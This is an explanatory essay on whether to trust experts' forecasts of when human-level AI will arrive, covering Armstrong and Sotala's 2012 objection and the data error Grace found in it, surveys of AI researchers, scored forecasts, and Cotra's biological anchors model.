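# Armstrong and Sotala's objection to relying on experts for AI timelines, and the replies

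## The 2012 finding, the objection built on it, and the error in the data

An AI timeline is a prediction of when AI of a stated level of ability will exist, given as a single date or as probabilities over many dates. People have published such predictions since the 1950s, usually about human-level AI, meaning a machine that can match humans across the range of mental work. Governments, companies and charities that want to prepare for such a machine need to know roughly when to expect it. Few can work out a date themselves, so they ask people who build AI and more or less trust the answer. This is usually called deference, which means adopting the experts' view because they hold it, without judging their arguments.

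Deferring to experts about when human-level AI will arrive only makes sense if they know something about the date that other people don't. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, concluded that experts probably don't. They reported that experts' predicted dates looked the same as those of non-experts and those in old predictions that had already failed. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace, of the forecasting project AI Impacts, showed that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

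The error left a good part of the paper unaffected, because Armstrong and Sotala had two separate grounds for doubting experts: psychological research on expertise and a collection of old predictions.

### Why dating AI is a hard task for experts

Psychologists have long studied which jobs let people gain real skill from experience. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), the journal article that followed the 2012 paper, gives the main result of that work, which is that how well experts do depends mostly on the nature of the task. Both papers reprint a table by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists ten features that help or hinder expert performance. The last column of the table below applies them to AI timelines.

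| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when | Dating human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| what they judge holds still | it keeps changing | Hinders |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour | Unclear |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree on it | Hinders |
| the problem is fairly predictable | it is less predictable | Hinders |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors | Helps |
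| the task repeats | the task is unique | Hinders |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable | Hinders |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible | Mostly hinders |
| the problem breaks into parts | it does not | Depends on the forecaster |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare | Hinders |

Armstrong and Sotala put only the row about errors firmly on the good side, since everyone expects errors in AI predictions. They left open whether a prediction about AI concerns a thing or a behaviour. They did not go through the remaining rows one by one, so several entries in the last column are based only on their general verdict that the task is very hard.

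Feedback matters most to how well experts predict. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow learns the next day whether it fell, and can improve over thousands of such forecasts, but a computer scientist who predicted in 1990 that human-level AI would arrive in 2040 had to wait fifty years for the first correction. Most people who predict AI never get one, so they rely on untested impressions. They can reduce the problem by breaking the question into parts, making interim predictions, or writing down a simple model and deriving the date from it. Armstrong and Sotala recommend all of these, and note with some surprise how few forecasters had done so.

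They also argue from disagreement among experts. People listen to experts because training and experience are supposed to produce insight. If other experts with the same training reach the opposite conclusion, the insight cannot have come from the training, and an outsider has no special skill at picking the right expert.

The psychology gives reason to expect poor forecasts of AI timelines, but it doesn't show how poor, because the table ranks tasks without measuring them. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 discussion post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that nothing in the table shows how much harder AI timelines are to predict than other things, or how accurate any forecast will be. Experts also predict some things well. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives the example of physicists, who predicted that the Higgs boson exists. There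 is also some reason to think that AI progress is smoother overall than it looks close up. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2017 survey of AI researchers, notes that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been strikingly regular, even though no one can foresee individual breakthroughs.

### The 95 predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for MIRI and gathered 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 onwards, 95 of which contained a timeline. This collection is called the MIRI dataset.

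The predictions took different forms, and Armstrong reduced each to one year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which someone gave AI a 50% chance of existing, and the median answer from a group. He didn't adjust the dates of people who had predicted only partial AI or only superintelligence, since the list held about as many of one as of the other. These rules still left room for judgement, because a phrase like "within thirty years" could mean a range or an end point. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later reworking of the collection, shows that under Armstrong's rules "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" may be recorded fifty years apart, though the two speakers probably mean much the same thing.

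Armstrong and Sotala then compared 62 predictions that they took to be by experts, meaning people in AI research, software and similar fields, with 33 that they took to be by journalists, writers and amateurs. The experts' dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between two predictions were common. But when Armstrong and Sotala counted how many years ahead each person had placed AI, they found a cluster between 16 and 25 years. That range included 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%).

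The two shares are close, but the groups are small. Chance alone typically moves the gap between shares from groups this size by about ten percentage points, so a real difference of fifteen points might easily have gone undetected.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their spread looked much like that of the others. Armstrong and Sotala found the similarity uncanny and thought it likely that newer forecasters were repeating old mistakes. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed. The failed group could not include anyone who said in 1990 that AI was sixty years off, so it was bound to lean towards short horizons however skilled the forecasters were.

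Bostrom offers an explanation for why forecasters might favour twenty years, which Carrigan (2023) quotes at length in *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change*. Two decades is near enough to hold attention and far enough off for a string of breakthroughs to seem possible. It may also be about as long as the rest of the forecaster's career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong.

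The data did not support the "Maes-Garreau law", which the magazine editor Kevin Kelly named in 2007. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for 55 predictors, and only 12 of them (22%) had predicted that AI would arrive within five years of their own expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait (r = -0.017).

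### The objection and the people who used it

Put as an argument against deference, the finding runs like this:

1. If AI experts had skill at dating human-level AI, their dates would look different from those of laypeople.
2. Their dates look the same.
3. So AI experts have no skill at this that laypeople lack.
4. Deferring to someone is only worthwhile if they have skill that one lacks oneself.
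5. So there is no reason to defer to AI experts about timelines.

The psychology of expertise offers a separate route to the claim that experts lack skill, one that needs no comparison with laypeople.

The clearest early use came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he cited the 95 predictions, the lack of difference between experts and non-experts, and the hump at 15 to 25 years, and concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". He also told readers to relax because malevolent AI is most likely centuries away. Brooks is himself an AI expert, so by his own argument that estimate is also a guess.

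Armstrong and colleagues repeated the comparison with new numbers in the 2014 journal article. Leaving out dates beyond 2100, they reported a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years for expert predictions and 27 years for non-expert ones, and concluded that there was no evidence of a difference. They used the same labels as before, so the article repeated the mistake.

In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) drew on the psychology, citing the table of task features as a reason to expect poor forecasts. Muehlhauser also proposed a milder version of the twenty-year story. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may say something between 10 and 50 years, because less than 10 seems absurd when nobody can see a path to it, and more than 50 seems overconfident.

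Since the correction, the objection has mostly been made without the comparison. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a 2025 review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, discounts the dates that AI researchers give, arguing that forecasting the field takes different skills from publishing in it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still cited the hump in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026 by the research organisation RAND. They list a "moving horizon" bias, a tendency for people to place AI 15 to 25 years off whenever they are asked, and warn that the finding comes from a limited dataset. They give more weight to the problem that no expert can have a track record on an event that has yet to happen.

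### Similar dates and equal skill

Suppose for a moment that the labels had been right. The argument would still have trouble getting from similar dates to equal skill.

Armstrong and Sotala compared what the two groups predicted, not how accurate they were, and wrote that the similarity "does not preclude the possibility of experts being more accurate". Their graphs showed how many years away each person placed the event, rather than the date they predicted, and the predictions were made over six decades. Two groups could therefore give similar numbers of years and still differ greatly in accuracy. For example, a prediction of "twenty years from now" had already failed if it was made in 1960, but could still come true if it was made in 2010.

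Laypeople may also get their views from experts, since journalists who write about the future of AI usually talk to AI researchers first. If the public fully adopted the experts' predictions, the two groups' dates would match however good the experts were. AI Impacts made this point and rated the similarity as weak evidence against expertise, even if it were real. It also argued that the fifty-year gaps show that many individual predictions are badly off, but that the middle of the whole collection may still be informative.

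Armstrong and Sotala advised readers who accept the objection to greatly widen their uncertainty around any AI timeline. Wider uncertainty makes both early and late dates more likely, next decade as well as next century, so it doesn't support the view that AI is far away. Nor does it support trusting one's own hunch. Armstrong and Sotala wrote in 2012 that all the problems with expert opinion apply to non-experts too, and that there was never a reason to trust non-experts in the first place. Armstrong and colleagues added that non-experts should not confidently reject expert judgement out of hand.

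### The misread column

Grace's main clue was that the published spreadsheet had no column that sorted people into experts and non-experts. Another column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, with eight possible entries: outside view (reasoning from similar past cases), causal model, non-causal model, philosophical argument, expert authority, non-expert authority, restatement, and unclear. The entry was "expert authority" for 62 predictions and something else for the other 33, which matched the sizes of the two groups in the paper. Sotala, who had coded the data, thought that the groups had been split by this entry.

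Grace worked out from the comments in the spreadsheet that "expert authority" covered experts who gave a date from intuition without giving reasons, and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. The remaining 33 cases included experts who had offered a model or an argument. The paper had therefore compared a group of experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts with a group of experts who gave reasons and most of the other laypeople.

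Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Rodney Brooks each appear in the data at least once as an expert and at least once as a non-expert. Kurzweil's classification depended on whether he mentioned trends in computer hardware on a given occasion. Brooks had cited the comparison as proof that experts and non-experts agree, although he was counted in both groups. These repeats make up only a little over a tenth of the data. Grace found other misclassified entries. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on general AI, were listed as non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach was listed as an expert.

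The label did track expertise to some degree. Grace counted only about ten plainly dubious entries among the 95, and about thirty more that were doubtful for other reasons, but never had time to re-sort everyone and rerun the comparison. Grace therefore showed that the published comparison could not settle the matter, but nobody showed that experts and non-experts differ in the way the paper denied. An AI Impacts page on the accuracy of AI predictions, dated June 2015, had already described the finding as in doubt because of errors in the analysis.

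### The predictors regrouped

A rough replacement exists. AI Impacts had cut the dataset from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, surveys counted as single predictions, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also sorted the predictors by occupation into four groups: researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim directly at human-level machines; other AI researchers; futurists; and everybody else. For Grace's post, Armstrong calculated what share of each group's predictions placed AI at different distances in the future. The table shows those shares beside AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000. A prediction's date is the earliest year at which the person's statement implies that AI is more likely than not.

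| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date (since 2000) | Number of predictions (since 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 | 16 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 | 6 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 | 6 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 | 41 |

Armstrong rightly called the data "incredibly sparse". Groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 would reproduce every percentage in the table. If those were the sizes, the 13% for "others" is one prediction out of eight, and one more optimistic prediction among the eight would double it.

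Even so, the median AGI researcher expected AI 18 years earlier than the median among other AI researchers, and the handful of outsiders were the most pessimistic. Whether "experts" differ from "non-experts" now depends on who counts as an expert. AGI researchers' predictions resemble those of futurists, as Armstrong noticed, while other AI researchers' predictions fall between those of the futurists and the rest.

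The table can't show who is right, because the dates fit two explanations that *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* raises. People who already believed that AI was close may have chosen to work on AGI, in which case their early dates reflect who joined the field. Or the researchers nearest to the problem may see most clearly how promising the work is.

In the cleaned data, the predictions still cluster near twenty years ahead, but less tightly than the original paper suggested. Armstrong judged that every group except "others" still favoured 10 to 25 years ahead. But that window spans about fifteen years and contains roughly 36% of all predictions, about the same share as the 2012 count found in a ten-year window.

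### Sotala's reply

Sotala publicly took responsibility for the mistake, which arose from a misunderstanding about what the column meant when one author passed the data to the other. Grace could catch it only because Armstrong and Sotala had published the spreadsheet. But in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala objected to readers who thought the error refuted the paper's whole conclusion, and listed three reasons for the conclusion that the error did not affect: experts disagree widely with one another, many past predictions have turned out false, and the psychological literature implies that expertise in this area should be very hard to acquire.

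Experts still disagree when the predictions are grouped correctly. Among AI researchers outside AGI, about a quarter of the predictions put AI 10 to 25 years away and nearly another quarter put it more than 75 years away, so they cannot all be right. The failed predictions also remain failures however the people who made them are classified, though there are only 15 and most date from before the "AI winter", the slump in the field during the 1980s and 1990s. The psychological argument didn't use the dataset, so the error doesn't affect it. When Muehlhauser revised the Open Philanthropy study in July 2016, two months after Grace's post, he deleted a phrase about experts and novices from a list of common complaints about AI forecasts but kept the table of task features as a reason for doubt.

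## Past forecasts and surveys of AI researchers

Two of the three reasons Sotala kept after the correction are that many of AI researchers' forecasts failed and that the researchers disagree with one another. The MIRI dataset is poorly suited to checking either claim, because it includes only statements that someone chose to make in public and that someone else happened to find.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, examined whether AI's history of hype is a reason to think today's forecasts are too optimistic. He read or skimmed several histories of the field, tracked down the original sources of many well-known predictions, and read them in context. His search was not systematic, and his findings are impressions rather than counts.

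### The early predictions in context

Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and some of it deserved its bad reputation. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

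Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate other famous examples. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some unstructured problems and serving customers face to face. But this context may soften the claim less than Muehlhauser thinks, because Simon was separating what machines could technically do from what it would be economical to have them do, and the twenty years applied to technical capability.

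The case against a 1970 article in *Life* magazine is much stronger. Its author, Brad Darrach, whom the MIRI dataset lists as an expert, quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

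Some leading scientists were cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy and Minsky tried and failed to make John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who called himself no expert on computers, more optimistic. Muehlhauser guesses that with less than 15 hours of study, spent mostly talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, he might have believed them, but that with more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He is guessing with hindsight, but the disagreement makes deference difficult, since somebody in 1961 who wanted to defer to the experts first had to choose between Minsky and Shannon.

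After about 1973 few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The search behind the MIRI dataset found only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolations of computing power. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against promising too much.

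The charge that AI experts have always been too optimistic is based largely on one period and a few prominent people. That weakens the argument from failed predictions, but it doesn't show that researchers can forecast accurately. Researchers mostly stopped giving dates after 1973, so there are few later predictions to check.

### Who made the collected forecasts

Muehlhauser also sorted the 65 predictions in AI Impacts' cleaned version of the MIRI dataset by who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a tight-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up 46 of the 65, or about 70%.

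Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the 1990s futurists, had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews and had co-founded MIRI, which commissioned the search for predictions. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers in other circles, such as the machine learning community, would have found quite different forecasts. If so, a pattern like the cluster near twenty years may be a habit of one social network, and it is weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

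In the revised version of his study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) still concluded that we know "very little" about them. He thought only very wide ranges were appropriate "for experts and laypeople alike", and his own 70% range ran from about 10 to 120 years. When he argued with other forecasters, he could sometimes change their minds about one of the reasons for their date, but they rarely changed the date, which suggests that they had not derived it from those reasons. He said the same might be true of his own forecasts.

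### Why surveys are better evidence than public statements

Public predictions suffer from selection bias, meaning that the people who make them are not typical of the group they are taken to represent. Someone who expects AI in fifteen years has a more exciting story to tell, and so more reason to write an article, than someone who expects it in eighty. A survey also reaches people who would never have volunteered a date.

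In the earliest known survey, in 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser's figures, only 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. So two years after the *Life* article, nearly three quarters of these researchers thought human-level machines were more than 20 years away. More than half were still too optimistic, because by 2022, fifty years after the survey, no machine matched adults across the board.

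AI Impacts tried to measure the bias by comparing seven sets of survey answers with public statements from similar kinds of people. The survey medians ranged from 2 years earlier to 23 years later than those of the statements, and AI Impacts estimated the typical difference at about a decade. For AI researchers outside AGI, the median was 2062 in surveys and 2051 in public statements. The 23-year gap is the least reliable because it is for people outside AI and futurism, and the MIRI dataset contains very few of them.

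Surveys have selection problems of their own. An often-cited survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013 produced a median date of 2040 from 170 people. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of them had attended a conference on AGI. This group was the most likely to reply (64% did, against 31% of everyone invited) and typically gave earlier dates than the rest. Sarma and colleagues add that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers, which could bias a survey even if everyone replied.

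### The Grace surveys

Katja Grace, who found the error in the 2012 paper, has led the largest series of surveys of AI researchers. She and her colleagues invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they had shown interest in human-level AI. They offered payment and said little about the subject beforehand. In 2016 they also compared respondents with about 400 researchers who had not replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports only small differences between the two groups in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin.

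The surveys cover two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and average the curves. The dates below are the years in which the average curve reaches 10% or 50%. They come mainly from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025.

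| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, during which ChatGPT came out. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the wider sample doesn't explain the shift. Researchers may have learned a lot that year, but over the same period they moved their dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, by only one year on average. Most of those milestones were less than ten years off, so their dates had less room to move, but the contrast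 still suggests that the HLMI date partly reflects the general mood.

Grace ran a fourth round of the survey in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, dated 31 October 2025, described that round's results as "coming soon".

### The 69-year gap

The strangest result in the table is the gap between its last two columns. The 2023 respondents put full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was even wider in 2016 and 2022. But occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task in a hospital better and more cheaply than people can, they can also do the surgeon's job. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive by the time HLMI does, or shortly afterwards.

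This looks like a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answers even though its content stays the same. In a clearer example from the surveys, half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of arriving, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive by a given year. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve of probability over time. But in 2023, the respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

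The survey did not present HLMI and the full automation of labour in quite the same way. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before dating the full automation of labour, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and to think of an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, add that some people may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have estimated when AI would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible, despite the instructions. These explanations would make respondents less inconsistent, but a policymaker would still have two dates 69 years apart and no good way to choose between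 them.

The gap supports the objection because it suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Someone who had worked out a date from evidence would not shift it by decades when the question changed from tasks to jobs. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. This reduces the concern about selection bias, since enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but it also means that most respondents lacked expertise in AI timelines despite their knowledge of AI.

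The 2016 survey data also support the objection. Seniority and citation counts made little difference to when researchers expected high-level machine intelligence, but respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. This pattern is hard to explain if the dates come mainly from technical knowledge.

One check supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human level since they started in it. Projecting that progress forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct HLMI question and far from the 93 years for full automation of labour. But human-level work in one's own area is easier to reach than HLMI, so the agreement is only loose.

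Grace and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They write that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, that the answers vary too widely for many to be close to the truth, and that the large framing effects make even the averages an unreliable guide. They still defend the surveys because the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor, and because researchers' knowledge of the technology and its progress puts them among the people best placed to make an educated guess. They want readers to combine the results with trend extrapolation, economic models and the views of professional forecasters. However, averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions, so it does not remove a bias that a question's wording introduces into everyone's answers.

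### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

The 2016 survey also asked researchers to forecast 32 nearer milestones. Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of them had happened by February 2023, compared with about 9 expected from the researchers' median answers.

Levermore then calculated the researchers' Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the probabilities they gave and the outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. He compared the researchers' score of 0.21 with several alternatives.

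| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' median forecasts | 0.21 |
| The same, with every milestone 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| The same, with every milestone 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| The same, with every milestone 1.5 times later | 0.27 (0.26 in Levermore's summary) |
| The same, with every milestone 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| The same dates, shuffled at random among milestones | 0.31 |
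| 50% for every milestone | 0.25 |
| A random probability for every milestone | 0.33 |

Both faster and slower versions of the forecasts did worse, so the researchers had the overall pace of progress about right. It is less clear whether they knew which milestones would come first. Ten of the 32 happened, so giving every milestone the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that percentage in 2016, but the researchers expected 9 milestones in total, and spreading that evenly over the list would have scored 0.22. The shuffled score of 0.31 came from a single random draw, and the average over all shuffles of Levermore's figures is about 0.27. The forecasts still show some sign of skill at telling milestones apart. Of the eight that the researchers gave at least an even chance, four had happened, compared with six of the other 24.

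Levermore acknowledges that some of his verdicts were subjective, and he thinks his rounding down of probabilities penalises the researchers unfairly. He also doubts that accuracy over five years is much evidence of accuracy over forty. He notes that he had no forecasts from other people on the same milestones, so he could not tell whether experts beat laypeople.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander graded the same list and at first found the forecasts astonishingly accurate. He counted six milestones that the researchers had placed too early and six that they had placed too late. He credited them with predicting that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023, a milestone that Levermore had marked as not yet met.

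Alexander then turned to the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions. Nine milestones had arrived earlier than its respondents expected and none later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Some had already happened when the survey went out. For example, an AI program had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents didn't expect a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. Respondents might have read such questions as tricks, so Alexander ruled that out by looking at milestones met after the survey closed. ChatGPT appeared about three months later and met five more, which the respondents had placed between four and ten years away.

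Alexander suspects that people answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable, about five for a moderately hard task and fifty for a very hard one, whatever the current year is. If everyone always did this, every forecast date would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, whereas no date would have moved if people were predicting particular calendar years and had learned nothing new. The median date moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 researchers did well partly because the numbers people usually give happened to fit the years that followed. Alexander still thinks that the surveys contain some information, and that readers will do worse if they replace them with a number made up on the spot.

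The 2022 errors also run against the usual complaint about hype, since these researchers expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI experts also underestimated progress over the 18 months to October 2026, though the general public did worse.

### Experts and non-experts asked the same question

The 2012 paper's comparison of experts with laypeople failed because of the mislabelled data. In early 2017 Walsh compared them directly by surveying 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing AI. All three groups estimated when a computer would match or beat an ordinary person's work in most professions, which is a weaker form of HLMI than the one in the Grace surveys.

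| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The non-experts' median date for an even chance was 22 years earlier than the AI experts'. On average, the non-experts also judged about 37 of 70 listed occupations to be at risk of automation within two decades, against 31 for the AI experts and 29 for the robotics experts. The premise that experts and laypeople give the same dates is therefore false here. The difference in dates is also the opposite of the one in AI Impacts' regrouping of the MIRI dataset, where the handful of outsiders gave the latest dates.

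Walsh's non-experts were not typical of the public. They had chosen to read about a machine beating top poker players and then fill in a questionnaire about automation, and 85% had a degree. A random sample might change the size of the gap between experts and non-experts, but only a very large correction would remove it.

Comparing the dates given by experts and non-experts does not prove that one group forecasts better, or that both forecast equally well. Walsh thought the experts were more cautious because they saw technical obstacles that the public overlooked, and he suggested dampening public expectations. Researchers' forecasts have since moved towards those of the non-experts. Respondents to the 2023 Grace survey gave 2047 for a more demanding version of HLMI, which is closer to the 2039 given by Walsh's non-experts than to the 2061 given by his AI experts.

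## Cotra's biological anchors as a model in place of expert judgement

Armstrong and Sotala recommended explicit models, which let readers check the steps behind a predicted date instead of trusting the expert who gives it. But in 2012 they also warned that the most popular such model, which projects computing power forward until it matches the brain, works only if AI needs hard work and no new insight. Hard work produces fairly steady progress, as when thousands of engineers make chips a little cheaper every year, but nobody can say when a missing insight will come.

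Muehlhauser gave such projections very little weight in 2016, because estimates of how much the brain computes differed by many orders of magnitude and a better algorithm can make up for a slower computer. He thought forecasters who corrected for the difficulty of software chose the correction by intuition. But he cited a 2012 review by Mullins suggesting that quantitative trends usually predict technology better than expert judgement does. He also complained that almost no forecaster gave enough detail for a critic to find the number they disagreed about.

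Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) when someone will be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

### The six anchors

A biological anchor is an estimate, based on brains or evolution, of the computation needed to train transformative AI. Cotra used six anchors, all assuming the algorithms of 2020, and measured each in FLOP (arithmetic operations). She weighted each anchor by her probability that it describes the training that would work with the least computation.

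| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What one brain computes by the age of 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model on the scale of the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain-scale model, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
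| Neural network, long horizon | The brain-scale model, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain doing about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. AI systems need far more practice than children do, so Cotra multiplied this by 1,000. Companies could probably already have afforded that much training, but none had produced a transformative system, so she cut off the lowest values, which moved the median to 10²⁸. For the evolution anchor, she assumed 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm, over about 10¹⁶ seconds.

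Cotra gave the neural network anchors 65% of the weight. She guessed that a transformative model would use 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her figure for the brain, and would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (adjustable numbers). Larger models need more training examples, and she estimated how many from how data needs had grown in existing models. The horizon is the length of one example, roughly how long the system must act before it gets feedback on its performance. With a horizon of 8.8 hours, the medium anchor's median, one example takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the total in the table implies roughly 10¹⁴ examples.

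Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her illustrations, a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

### From computation to a date

Three trends close the gap between the computation a system needs and the computation someone can buy. Chips get cheaper, companies spend more, and better algorithms reduce the requirement. If the shortfall is a factor G, it takes log₂(G) doublings to close it. When requirements halve every h years, and computation per dollar and spending double every d and s years, the three rates add up:

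years to crossing = log₂(G) / (1/h + 1/d + 1/s)

Cotra assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would then buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor requires 75 million times as much, or about 26 doublings. She assumed that this requirement would halve every 2 years, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and spending would double every 2 years. Together, these trends would narrow the gap by 1.4 doublings a year, so the largest training run would meet the requirement 18.7 years after the start of 2025.

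The formula leaves out two limits. Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which in this example stops the fast growth at about $400 billion in 2042. She also capped the total gain from better algorithms, which for this anchor is a factor of 1,000. The table shows how the crossing date moves when only h changes.

| Requirements halve every | Crossing without limits | Crossing with both limits |
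|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 2047 | 2050 |
| 2 years (Cotra's value) | 2044 | 2044 |
| 16 months | 2041 | 2044 |
| 7.6 months | 2036 | 2044 |

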